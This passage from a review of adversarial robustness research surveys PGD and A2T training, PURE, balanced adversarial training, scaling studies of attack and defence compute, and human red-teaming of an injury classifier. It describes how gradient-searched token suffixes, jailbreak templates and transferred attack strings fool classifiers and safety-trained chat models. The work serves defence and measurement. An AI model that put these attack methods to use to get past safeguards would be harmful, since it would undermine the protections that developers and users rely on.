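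Yoo and Qi had found the opposite on IMDB, where A2T training protected BERT against the A2T attack much better than back-translation did. A2T training also lowered TextFooler's success rate in their tests, whereas here the rate rose from 80.6% to 86.5%. Because the two teams got conflicting results with the same model, training method and reviews, neither result is a safe basis for ranking back-translation against adversarial rewriting.

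### The conflict with the 2021 benchmark

The results for embedding perturbation conflict too. In the 2021 benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, PGD training more than doubled BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler. The success rates reported by Altinisik and colleagues imply that PGD training lowered this accuracy from about 18% to 5%. Across their four attacks and two datasets, PGD made the model easier to attack in five of the eight combinations.

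The size of the perturbations is one possible cause. Altinisik and colleagues limited their L2 length to 0.003. In the benchmark, PGD gave little protection against TextFooler with a limit of 0.01 and much more with 0.1. At 0.003, one would expect hardly any protection. But the paper's algorithm clips the perturbation to between −0.003 and +0.003, which suggests a separate limit on each coordinate. For a review of 208 tokens with 768 coordinates each, this would allow a total length of

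0.003 × √(208 × 768) ≈ 1.2

That is more than FreeLB++ can reach in 30 steps of 0.03, though three steps might not get that far. The two readings differ by a factor of 400, so we can conclude little from comparing the budgets. A tiny budget would explain why training didn't protect the model, but not why it made the model easier to attack, since a model trained on almost unperturbed texts should be about as easy to attack as ordinary BERT.

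The limits on the attacks probably differed as well. The benchmark let the attacker change only 10% of the words in a film review, whereas Altinisik and colleagues mention no cap. An attacker allowed to change more words could cancel out a modest gain in robustness. But TextFooler succeeded against ordinary BERT less often in their tests (80.6%) than in the benchmark (88.8%), so their version of the attack wasn't stronger overall.

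Much of the disagreement on MR seems to come from the baselines, which were ordinary BERT models. Wang, Xiao and colleagues, who used the attacks' default limits, found that PGD lowered TextFooler's success rate from 93.8% to 86.7%. Altinisik and colleagues found that PGD raised it from 82.1% to 87.8%. The two PGD models were almost equally easy to attack, but the baselines differed by nearly 12 points. The PGD model of Altinisik and colleagues would have looked more robust than BERT if measured against the other team's baseline. The difference in baselines doesn't explain the results on IMDB, where the PGD model of Altinisik and colleagues did worse than any team's ordinary BERT.

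PGD's effect also depended on the attack. It cut A2T's success rate from 59.5% to 43.0% on IMDB and from 33.8% to 20.9% on MR, while TextFooler's rose on both. The two attacks use the same kind of synonyms, but A2T ranks words by their gradients and TextFooler ranks them by how much deleting each one changes the model's prediction. PGD training flattens the loss along those gradients, which may make A2T's ranking less useful without making the model more robust to the synonyms. If so, part of the drop in A2T's success rate comes from a poorer ranking rather than a larger robust region. Testing this would require running both attacks on the same models while varying only the training budget.

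### PURE: robustness without adversarial examples

PURE, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids the search for adversarial examples altogether. It takes the token vectors from BERT's last layer and removes the direction in which they are largest overall. If X is the table of token vectors and v₁ is that direction, with length 1, the new table is

X′ = X − (X·v₁)·v₁ᵀ

For example, if a text has two tokens with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), their main direction is (1, 0). Removing it takes away what the tokens share and leaves what distinguishes them, (0, 1) and (0, −1). A self-attention step with no trainable parameters then mixes the vectors, and the model averages them and classifies the text. The developer fine-tunes the whole model on the original data in the usual way.

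Wang, Xiao and colleagues reason that frequent words tend to line up with the main direction, which gives attackers a predictable way to move a text across the boundary. Spreading the vectors more evenly should leave fewer such weak spots. They did not test this by measuring distances to the boundary.

The next table compares PURE's accuracy and times with those of other defences on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Accuracy is in per cent, and times are multiples of ordinary BERT's. AdvFooler is the method that adds noise to a trained model's hidden representations.

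| Method | Training time | Time to label a text | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.0 | 84.4 | 2.3 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 3.3 | 1.0 | 84.1 | 9.9 |
| FreeLB, 5 steps | 2.6 | 1.0 | 85.5 | 11.5 |
| AdvFooler | 1.0 | 1.5 | 83.5 | 4.7 |
| PURE | 1.2 | 1.1 | 82.2 | 17.2 |

PURE needed less than half the training time of FreeLB. But across six classification datasets, its clean accuracy averaged 1.7 points lower than ordinary BERT's, and was 3.5 points lower on the product reviews in CR, while FreeLB's averaged 0.7 points higher. FreeLB's extra training time might be worthwhile for a developer who expects few attacks.

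PURE also made BERT more robust than training on adversarially rewritten sentences did. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues added one to four such rewrites of every SST-2 training sentence, robustness rose with the number of rewrites but levelled off at three or four, still below what PURE achieved.

PURE and GAT can't be ranked using the published figures. On SST-2 under TextFooler, ordinary BERT kept 32.8% accuracy in GAT's experiment but only 6.3% in PURE's. GAT's test was probably easier because the attacker could change only about two words per sentence.

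Removing the main direction accounts for only part of PURE's effect. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler rose to 10.3% with this step alone, 16.1% with the self-attention step alone, and 30.4% with both. The method was less effective on Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text, where removing one direction raised accuracy only from 5.7% to 9.1%.

Randomness also contributes to PURE's accuracy under attack. To save time, PURE estimates the main direction with a randomized method, so the model's scores can vary slightly between queries. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues calculated the direction exactly, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, where ordinary BERT had 2.3%. They suggest that the unpredictable output makes effective attacks harder to construct. Nearly all the protection on MRPC may therefore come from disrupting the attack's search,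 with little or no growth in the robust region.

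## From 2022: when the protected region takes in changes of meaning

Attack tests treat every permitted rewrite of a text as having the same correct label as the original, so they count a classifier as robust when its prediction stays the same. If the rewrite has changed the correct label, the unchanged prediction is an error, but the test scores it as a success.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, named the two opposite errors. A fickle classifier changes its label although the right answer has stayed the same. An obstinate classifier keeps its label although the right answer has changed. If f(x) is the classifier's label for a text and O(x) is the right one, an altered version x′ of a correctly labelled text exposes

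fickleness if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and O(x′) = O(x)
obstinacy if f(x′) = f(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x)

Chen and colleagues found both errors in a BERT model trained on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. One question was "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and the other was "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" They changed one word of the first question:

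| Change to the first question | Right answer | BERT's answer (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | Same (92.2%) |
| Synonym: "digital" becomes "digitized" | Same | Different (92.3%) |
| Antonym: "difference" becomes "sameness" | Different | Same (97.6%) |

### When a ball crosses the true boundary

A classifier's decision boundary can differ from the true boundary, where the right answer changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measure the distance from an input to the true boundary as the length of the smallest change that gives the input a different right answer:

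ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) ≠ O(x) }

They leave out changes that make the input meaningless. If the training budget ε is larger than ε*, the ball around x contains inputs whose correct label differs from x's, and adversarial training teaches the classifier to give them x's label.

Reducing the budget may leave the classifier fickle. Suppose that in some embedding space "bad" lies at distance 1 from "good" and "superb" at distance 1.5. A ball of radius 0.8 around "good" contains neither word, so training on it may not stop the prediction from changing when "superb" replaces "good". A ball of radius 1.2 contains "bad" but not "superb", and any ball large enough to contain "superb" also contains "bad".

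A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would place each input closer to every input with the same correct label than to any input with a different one, so a program could classify any input correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

They demonstrated the problem on MNIST digits, using a network proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They altered digits within that limit so that people would read them differently. Most people agreed on a new label for 37% of the digits altered by a program and 88% of those altered by hand. The network's labels matched people's on only 60% of the first group and 12% of the second. These figures are close to the shares of digits that people still read as before, so the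 network's errors apparently came from keeping its original labels, as the proof guaranteed.

The distances Yang and colleagues measured between classes don't rule this out. They compared images within a dataset, and an altered digit can lie between two such images.

For text, the risk depends on the method. The small balls used to improve clean accuracy probably contain no other word's embedding, but one wrong entry in a synonym list puts a text with a different meaning inside the protected region.

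### Synonym training and antonym attacks

Chen and colleagues tested whether training against synonym swaps makes a model more obstinate. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on the Quora pairs and on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. They compared ordinary training with A2T, which trains on successful rewrites, and SAFER, which swaps in random synonyms throughout training.

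Their synonym attack could replace any number of words, using the same synonym lists as the SAFER training. Their antonym attack could replace only one word, and it succeeded if the model kept its label. They ran the antonym attack only on pairs where an antonym was likely to change the right answer, so they left out MNLI pairs labelled "neutral" and Quora pairs that were already different questions.

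The table gives attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better. The MNLI figures are for the "mismatched" development set, whose texts come from sources absent from the training data. BAT is the remedy Chen and colleagues proposed.

| Training | MNLI, BERT: synonym | Antonym | MNLI, RoBERTa: synonym | Antonym | Quora, BERT: synonym | Antonym | Quora, RoBERTa: synonym | Antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
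| Ordinary | 41.2 | 58.6 | 34.6 | 57.7 | 21.2 | 44.9 | 18.9 | 40.5 |
| A2T | 24.8 | 57.9 | 21.1 | 58.2 | 14.7 | 36.3 | 13.0 | 42.4 |
| SAFER | 12.6 | 65.1 | 11.1 | 69.5 | 4.8 | 50.1 | 4.9 | 46.1 |
| BAT, pairwise | 29.6 | 36.7 | 30.6 | 39.3 | 16.0 | 22.5 | 16.6 | 15.3 |
| BAT, triplet | 29.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonyms but made every model more vulnerable to antonyms. For BERT on MNLI, it cut the success rate of the synonym attack from 41.2% to 12.6% but raised that of the antonym attack from 58.6% to 65.1%. Clean accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 83.7%, too little to reveal the added vulnerability.

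A2T did not consistently make models more vulnerable to the antonym attack. On MNLI it cut the synonym attack's success rate against BERT to 24.8% and left the antonym attack's about level, and on the Quora pairs it lowered both. A2T also protected less against synonyms, so vulnerability to antonyms may grow with the strength of that protection. In line with this, training SAFER in smaller batches lowered the synonym attack's success rate further and raised the antonym attack's. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym, they found the same trade-off on the Quora pairs but no significant one on MNLI.

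The antonym figures probably overstate obstinacy, because some antonym substitutions leave the correct label unchanged. Chen and colleagues give the example "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", which implies "we should have some outdoor activities". The implication still holds if "great" becomes "bad", so a model is right to keep its label. The test nevertheless counts this as a successful attack. Part of the rise under SAFER could therefore come from models correctly keeping their labels.

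Pairs edited by people would avoid this problem. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) links obstinate examples to test sets that pair each text with a copy given the smallest edit that changes its label, which shows where the true boundary lies.

### Balanced Adversarial Training

Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT) teaches the model to treat the two kinds of edit differently. For each training text x, it makes a synonym version xₛ and an antonym version xₐ by random swaps, without attacking the model. It then pulls the model's representation of xₛ towards that of x and pushes that of xₐ away. The pairwise version minimises

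L(f(x), y) + α · d(x, xₛ) + β · max(0, m − d(x, xₐ))

and the triplet version minimises

L(f(x), y) + λ · max(0, d(x, xₛ) + m − d(x, xₐ))

Here L is the ordinary loss, d is a distance from 0 to 1 based on the cosine between two representations, and α, β and λ are weights. The margin m sets how far the antonym version is pushed from the original. With m = 0.4, the pairwise loss stops pushing once the antonym version is 0.4 from the original, while the triplet loss continues until the antonym version is 0.4 farther from the original than the synonym version is.

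Suppose the synonym version starts at distance 0.3 and the antonym version at 0.1, so the antonym version is closer when it should be farther away. With a margin m of 1 and all weights set to 1, the added penalty is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 under both formulas. If training changes the distances to 0.1 and 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.3 under both. The formulas agree because the "max" has no effect when m is 1 and no distance exceeds 1. Chen and colleagues got their best results with margins close to 1, where the formulas differ little except in their weights. The triplet formula's better results on antonyms are therefore weak evidence that it is the better formula.

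BAT reduced both kinds of error for both models. For BERT on MNLI, the triplet version lowered the antonym attack's success rate by 24 points and the synonym attack's by 12, with clean accuracy at 85.0%. SAFER lowered the synonym attack's success rate by 29 points, so BAT gave less than half as much protection against that attack. For RoBERTa on the Quora pairs, BAT lowered the synonym attack's success rate by only 2 points.

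BAT trained on the same antonym lists that the attack used, so its gains may shrink against unfamiliar words, as the gains of synonym-based defences did in the 2021 benchmark. Tests with negation or with antonyms from another source would show whether BAT moves the boundary towards the true one or mainly learns the list.

Later work has applied the same idea to other models. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) starts from 50,000 sentences and trains an encoder to keep "I will probably go to school" close to "I will go to school" and "I will not go to school" far from it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) covers reward models, which score a language model's answers. Some of its training examples teach the reward model to respond to real differences in quality, and others teach it to ignore features such as length and formatting.

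### How often automatic rewrites keep their meaning

All these methods need a program to decide which rewrites keep the meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether two attacks preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale where 4 means "agree". TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and those of an earlier genetic attack averaged 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

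Attacks often choose poor substitutes, even when they take them from a dictionary. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that the PWWS attack had replaced in AG News items. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the word as used in the sentence, while 75.4% were synonyms for another sense of it. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits but "urge" does not. But a news item with several clumsy words usually keeps its topic, so many of these rewrites probably still had the right label. In a sentiment task, a single wrong word can more easily change the correct label.

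Attacks rely on similarity checks to remove bad substitutes, and Chiang and Lee found that each check misses a different kind:

- The word vectors that TextFooler uses separated true synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but were poor at separating them from synonyms of the wrong sense.
- The sentence encoder gave antonym swaps about the same similarity scores as synonym swaps. Even after random common words had replaced several of the originals, scores stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower.
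- The grammar checker found an average of 0.97 errors per text after Chiang and Lee had put 4.37 verbs into the wrong form.

Attacks also tend to find the changes of meaning that the checks miss, since a rewrite that changes the meaning is more likely to change the label. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences, but for only 71% of nearby sentences that the search had selected as vulnerable to the swap.

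Newer similarity measures have the same weakness. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to Quebec statutes, such as replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), which turns a duty into an option. Each measure's range runs from its score for identical sentences to its score for unrelated ones. On average, the edits shifted the scores of seven embedding-based measures by only 2% to 4% of that range, compared with 37% for a language model acting as a judge and 67% for a model that checked whether each sentence implied the other.

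Checking implication in both directions therefore looks like a better filter, but Baral notes that the edits resemble the examples such models train on, and did not test whether the models also react to harmless paraphrases. The models also perform the same task as the MNLI classifiers in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so an attacker may be able to fool both the filter and the classifier. Language models used as judges don't solve the problem either. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), one judge accepted 88% to 97% of edits meant to leave the property under study unchanged, and a stricter one accepted 44% to 72%.

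### What wrong labels do to the boundary

Suppose a training set contains 80 negative reviews that call the food "bad". An attack then adds 20 positive reviews in which "bad" has replaced "good", and the developer keeps the label "positive". If the model cannot otherwise tell the two groups apart, it minimises its loss by giving such reviews an 80% probability of being negative, instead of approaching 100%. The score gap is then ln(80/20), or about 1.39. With 80 wrong rewrites, the gap is zero and reviews that call the food "bad" lie on the decision boundary. With more than 80, the model classifies them as positive.

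A large network can use other clues, so it may learn the wrong label only for texts that closely resemble the rewritten review. Clean accuracy would then hardly change, but the model would be obstinate on texts close to that review.

Morris and colleagues attacked the 9,595 training snippets of a film-review dataset and added the successful rewrites to BERT's training set. Adding TextFooler's 7,382 rewrites slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test snippets, while adding 825 rewrites from a version with stricter limits slightly raised it. Neither set made the model significantly more robust. TextFooler's set was also about nine times as large, so the quality of the rewrites may not be the only reason for the difference in accuracy.

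### Obstinacy in recent language models

Some of the strongest recent evidence of obstinacy comes from medicine. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 language models on 284 questions about fixed cases and 183 in which a changed patient detail decides whether a safety rule applies. Every model did worse on the changed cases, where accuracy averaged 45.1%, compared with 63.6% on the fixed cases.

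The models were better at applying a warning (57.7% correct) than at withdrawing one that no longer applied (37.1%). Under one rule, older patients whose kidney clearance is below 30 millilitres per minute should get a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol. For a patient with a clearance of 52, a model correctly stated that no listed drug needed a lower dose, but then answered "tramadol". When models wrongly kept a warning, they mentioned the changed detail 85.6% of the time, so most of these errors didn't come from overlooking it.

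The most accurate model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not share this bias. It was right on 77.9% of the questions that required withdrawing a warning and 74.6% of those that required applying one. Hou and colleagues found that obstinacy is common, but they did not study adversarial training, so their results do not show that training for robustness causes it.

Memorised solutions are another possible cause. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) reports that models applied familiar methods to mathematics problems altered so that those methods no longer worked. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found that models often lost more than 60% of their accuracy after subtle changes to the conditions of elementary problems.

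Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested six models on 50 programming problems. When they reversed a key word, such as "max" to "min", a correct program should have failed the original problem's tests, but only 54% did. Some of those may have failed because they were faulty, since the models had failed 8% to 15% of the problems before any change. When the researchers deleted 90% of the problem text but left a descriptive function name, 85% of the programs still passed. The models had evidently recognised the problem from the name.

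Obstinacy and fickleness can occur in the same model. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. On one type of problem, Qwen3-32B kept its first answer in 48.3% of cases where the right answer had changed, and reacted to 78.6% of a set of updates that should have made no difference.

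## 2024 to 2025: model size and the computing costs of attack and defence

Most of the classifiers in the experiments so far were versions of BERT with about 110 million parameters, and language models have since become far larger. Larger models usually make fewer mistakes on ordinary texts, but their decision boundaries could still run close to those texts. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers of very different sizes before and after adversarial training. They also measured the computation used for attack and defence, to find out which side gains more when both use more computation.

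### Ten sizes of one model

Howe and colleagues mainly used Pythia, a family of ten language models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. They replaced each model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that scores classes, and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples. The resulting classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. For some experiments they used Qwen2.5, a newer family, in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

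There were six classification tasks. The table gives the lowest clean accuracy (in per cent) among the training runs for the smallest and largest Pythia models.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1 | 95.5 |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful? | 60.9 | 60.9 |
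| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless? | 59.4 | 68.8 |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| WordLength | Is the first word longer than the second? | 87.6 | 96.0 |

The attacks add a short string of tokens, usually nonsense, to the end of the unchanged text. The strongest of the three uses the classifier's gradients to improve ten added tokens step by step, separately for each text. Of the other two, one chooses tokens at random and the other searches using only the model's outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten positions allow about 10⁴⁷ endings, so no attack can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

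Adding nonsense to a text is less likely to change the right answer than swapping in a bad synonym. In PasswordMatch and WordLength, added nonsense can't change the answer, because the instructions tell the classifier to ignore anything after the passwords or words. For the other tasks, the team checked a random sample of attacked texts by hand.

### Size without adversarial training

Size alone did not reliably protect the classifiers. On IMDB, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on Harmless but not on Spam.

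Three studies from 2026 also looked at model size without adversarial training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all from one series trained on 26 million comparisons between answers. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to attack. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score more often in the larger models.

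*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared chat models from several developers. Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 18.4% against one with 8 billion, and 62.0% against a Mistral model with 7 billion. The models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

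Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, prove a more favourable result for a simplified one-layer model that learns a linear rule from examples in its prompt. The model can tolerate a shift in the task that grows at least as fast as the square root of its capacity, so four times the capacity allows at least twice the shift. But the theorem covers changes to the whole task, not the edits to single texts that an attacker makes to fool a classifier.

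More computation helped the attacker much more consistently than size helped the defender. Howe and colleagues plotted the odds of a successful attack against the compute spent on it, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line on such a plot means that

p / (1 − p) = c · Kᵃ

where p is the attack success rate, K is the attack's compute, and c and a are constants for each model and task. For example, suppose that a is 0.5 and an attack succeeds on 10% of texts, which gives odds of 1 to 9. With 100 times the compute, the odds rise tenfold to 10 to 9, and the attack succeeds on 53%.

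### A training loop that renews its attacks

Starting from the fine-tuned classifier and an empty pool of attacked texts, Howe and colleagues repeated these steps:

1. Take 200 training texts, attack the current classifier on each, and add the attacked versions to the pool under their original labels.
2. Draw 1,000 texts from the pool and the clean training data. The first round uses 200 attacked texts and 800 clean ones. The attacked share grows by 200 a round until the fourth, which uses 800 attacked and 200 clean, and then stays the same.
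3. Train the classifier for one pass on these 1,000 texts and save a copy for testing.
4. Begin the next round with a stronger attack.

From the fifth round on, the pool holds more attacked texts than a round can use, so Howe and colleagues favour recent texts and those with a high loss. They rank the pool by recency and by loss, average the two ranks, and give a text with average rank r a sampling weight of exp(0.005r). An increase of about 140 in r therefore doubles a text's chance of selection.

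The attack starts at about 8 steps per text and reaches 64 in the last round. A model with a billion parameters trains for eight rounds, so its attack gains seven steps each round. With a fixed number of steps, the attack would rarely succeed in the later rounds.

Each round of training moves the boundary, so an ending that fooled the classifier in round one may have a very low loss by round three and contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Running the attack again shows where the current boundary lies close to the texts. Yoo and Qi's A2T-trained model likewise handled old rewrites well but was still vulnerable to new ones.

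Keeping some old examples probably also helps, because they would penalise the back-and-forth swings Balcan and colleagues found in classifiers refitted only to the latest attack.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the gradient attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The attack in this test took 128 steps, twice as many as the strongest attack used in training. Further rounds brought success rates below 5% at every model size. Five rounds produce only 1,000 attacked texts, or one for every 20 texts in the training data. So few examples may be enough because they all end in nonsense, and the classifier can learn to give the end of the text less weight.

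Clean accuracy usually held steady or improved, whereas training on rewritten sentences had lowered it in the BERT experiments by Altinisik and colleagues. This may be because adding tokens to an intact text is less likely to make its label wrong than rewriting it.

Even after adversarial training, longer attacks succeeded more often, and the success rate did not level off in these tests. It should have levelled off if training had enclosed most texts in regions that no ten-token ending could move them out of. Some of the protection therefore probably comes from making the harmful endings harder to find.

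### Fewer examples, more computation

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each example. But they needed more computation in total, because each forward and backward pass required more.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put numbers on both trends using the data that Howe and colleagues had released. He registered his analysis plan before looking at the results. For eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, he calculated how much adversarial training it took to bring the gradient attack's success rate on Spam down to 10%, with clean accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. If N is the number of parameters, then approximately

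compute needed ∝ N^0.60
examples needed ∝ N^−0.42

A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times the compute but only 38% as many examples. The compute needed to process an example grows roughly in proportion to model size N, so total compute should grow as N × N^−0.42 = N^0.58, close to the measured exponent of 0.60.

Pretraining compute grows in proportion to N for these models, so the compute used for adversarial training falls relative to it, from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On the other three tasks that Canale analysed, the compute exponent was between 0.35 and 0.49.

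These exponents are uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.60 estimate runs from 0.42 to 0.78, and the training schedule changed with model size. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, to spend similar amounts of compute on every model, so the attack grew stronger much more slowly for small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the small models' compute figures, which would make the true exponent higher. The four smallest models shared one schedule, but the estimate for those four alone is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether Canale is right.

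### When attacker and defender both double their compute

Howe and colleagues measured compute in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. For a model with N parameters and D tokens, a forward pass takes about 2ND operations and a backward pass about 4ND. The defender's total includes both searching for attacked texts and training on them.

For each model size, they plotted the compute an attacker needs per text to succeed 2% of the time against the compute the defender spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

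attack compute needed = c · (defence compute)ˢ

If the slope were exactly 1, doubling the defence compute would double the compute an attack needs to keep the same success rate. If the slope is 0.7, doubling the defence compute multiplies the compute needed by 2^0.7, or about 1.62, so an attacker who also doubles their compute has 23% more than they need. After ten doublings, both sides are using 1,024 times their original compute, but the attack needs only 128 times as much as before, so the attacker has eight times what they need.

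The slope was below 1 at every size in the study, so the attacker gained whenever both sides doubled their compute. Adversarial training still helped, because it increased the compute needed for an attack. A defender also spends compute on training only once, however many texts the classifier later labels, while an attacker has to spend it again for each text.

The lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so an attack took more compute for the same amount of defence. Howe and colleagues conjecture that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. Suppose that for the same defence compute, an attack on a larger model takes 1.5 times as much compute as one on a smaller model. A developer who moves to the larger model and doubles the adversarial training would multiply the compute needed for an attack by 1.62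 × 1.5, or about 2.4. Attack compute would then grow by more than defence compute, which only doubles, although the slope for each model is still below 1.

The conjecture holds only if the lines keep shifting beyond 11.6 billion parameters, the largest size that the team trained adversarially. It also doesn't count pretraining the larger model as defence compute, although pretraining does add to the compute needed for defence unless the developer needs the larger model for other reasons.

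The evidence that adversarial training works better on larger models is mixed. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, a workshop version of the study, that larger models "respond substantially more effectively" to it. In the full study, large and small models improved at similar rates, and large models that started with a lead kept it but didn't extend it.

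Attackers must also have no method that takes less compute than a gradient search on the large model itself. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute attacks needed against Qwen2.5 chat models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. One attack was a gradient search, and another wrapped each request in ready-made templates. The table gives compute in trillions of operations needed to succeed on half the requests, and the success rate for ten attempts in per cent.

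| Parameters | Gradient search: compute | Success | Templates: compute | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99 | 8.2 | 99 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81 | 13.4 | 98 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73 | 22.8 | 94 |

The computation needed for the gradient search rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the computation needed for the templates rose only 2.8-fold. Most of the 20-fold rise comes from the computation per step, which grows almost in proportion to the model's size, about 15-fold here. The template figure includes the computation used by a separate model that judges the replies. Because that model is the same size in every test, the figure understates how much the target's own computation grew.

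Ehghaghi and colleagues also ran the gradient search on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and used the resulting strings against a different model with 8 billion parameters. The strings succeeded on 15% of requests, and more search steps soon stopped helping. An attacker who can accept a low success rate may therefore save computation by searching on the smaller model. These chat models had not received the adversarial training that Howe and colleagues used, so the experiments test only an assumption behind the conjecture.

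Howe and colleagues point out that finding training examples with a gradient search over tokens takes more compute than perturbing a model's internal vectors, as FreeLB does with embeddings. They suggest that perturbing internal vectors might raise the slope enough to favour the defender, but they did not test this.

The attacker's budget also affects how effective a defence appears. Tamber and colleagues attacked a search model before and after adversarial training, each time with both a small budget and a larger one that allowed about 16 times as many candidate texts. The training seemed to lower the attack's success rate much more when the budget was small.

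### Moving the added tokens

All the attacks used in training added tokens to the end of the text. Howe and colleagues tested whether the protection depended on that position by inserting tokens 90% of the way through the text, and then at the start.

Large Pythia models kept most of their protection on Spam when the attack tokens were inserted near the end of the text instead of at the end. Smaller ones improved more slowly during training, and some stopped improving. The size a model needed depended on the task: models with about half a billion parameters adapted to the new position on Spam, but a Qwen2.5 model of that size did not on the harder Harmless task. The slope of attack compute against defence compute was also lower than for tokens at the end, so additional training added less protection.

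When the tokens were placed at the start of the text, no model of any size was reliably protected. The robust region had grown to include many endings that were not in the training data, but it did not include similar nonsense placed before the same text.

Part of the difference may come from how Pythia and Qwen2.5 process text. In both models, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Tokens added at the end therefore leave the representations of the original words unchanged, so the classifier can learn to rely on those words and discount what follows. Tokens added at the start can alter the representation of every later word, while tokens inserted 90% of the way through can affect only the last tenth, which fits the intermediate result.

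Because of the same property, the model has to recompute the whole text for every candidate string when the tokens are at the start, so this test took a lot of computation. Howe and colleagues therefore ran it with only one random seed, rather than the three or more they used to test ordinary fine-tuned classifiers.

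## From 2022: protection against attacks not used in training

The classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained to resist nonsense at the end of a text remained vulnerable to nonsense at the start. Developers rarely know which edits an attacker will choose, so several teams have tested models against attacks not used in training.

### People searching for missed injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) set no limit on the attacker's edits. Their classifier screened a model that read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. The classifier had to reject any proposal that introduced an injury to a character. An attacker could write anything, as long as human readers agreed that it involved an injury. No ball or synonym list describes this set of allowed attacks, so people had to judge every label.

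The team first trained a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters on 166,210 story snippets, then added new examples in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote snippets that they believed contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a large language model, paraphrased these snippets. The team kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier had failed to reject.
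3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and ranked possible replacements by how far each lowered the score. This gave 4,904 more examples.

Human labellers found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases. An automatic method would have labelled them all as injuries, adding many errors to the training set.

The table shows how long contractors took on average to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

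| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

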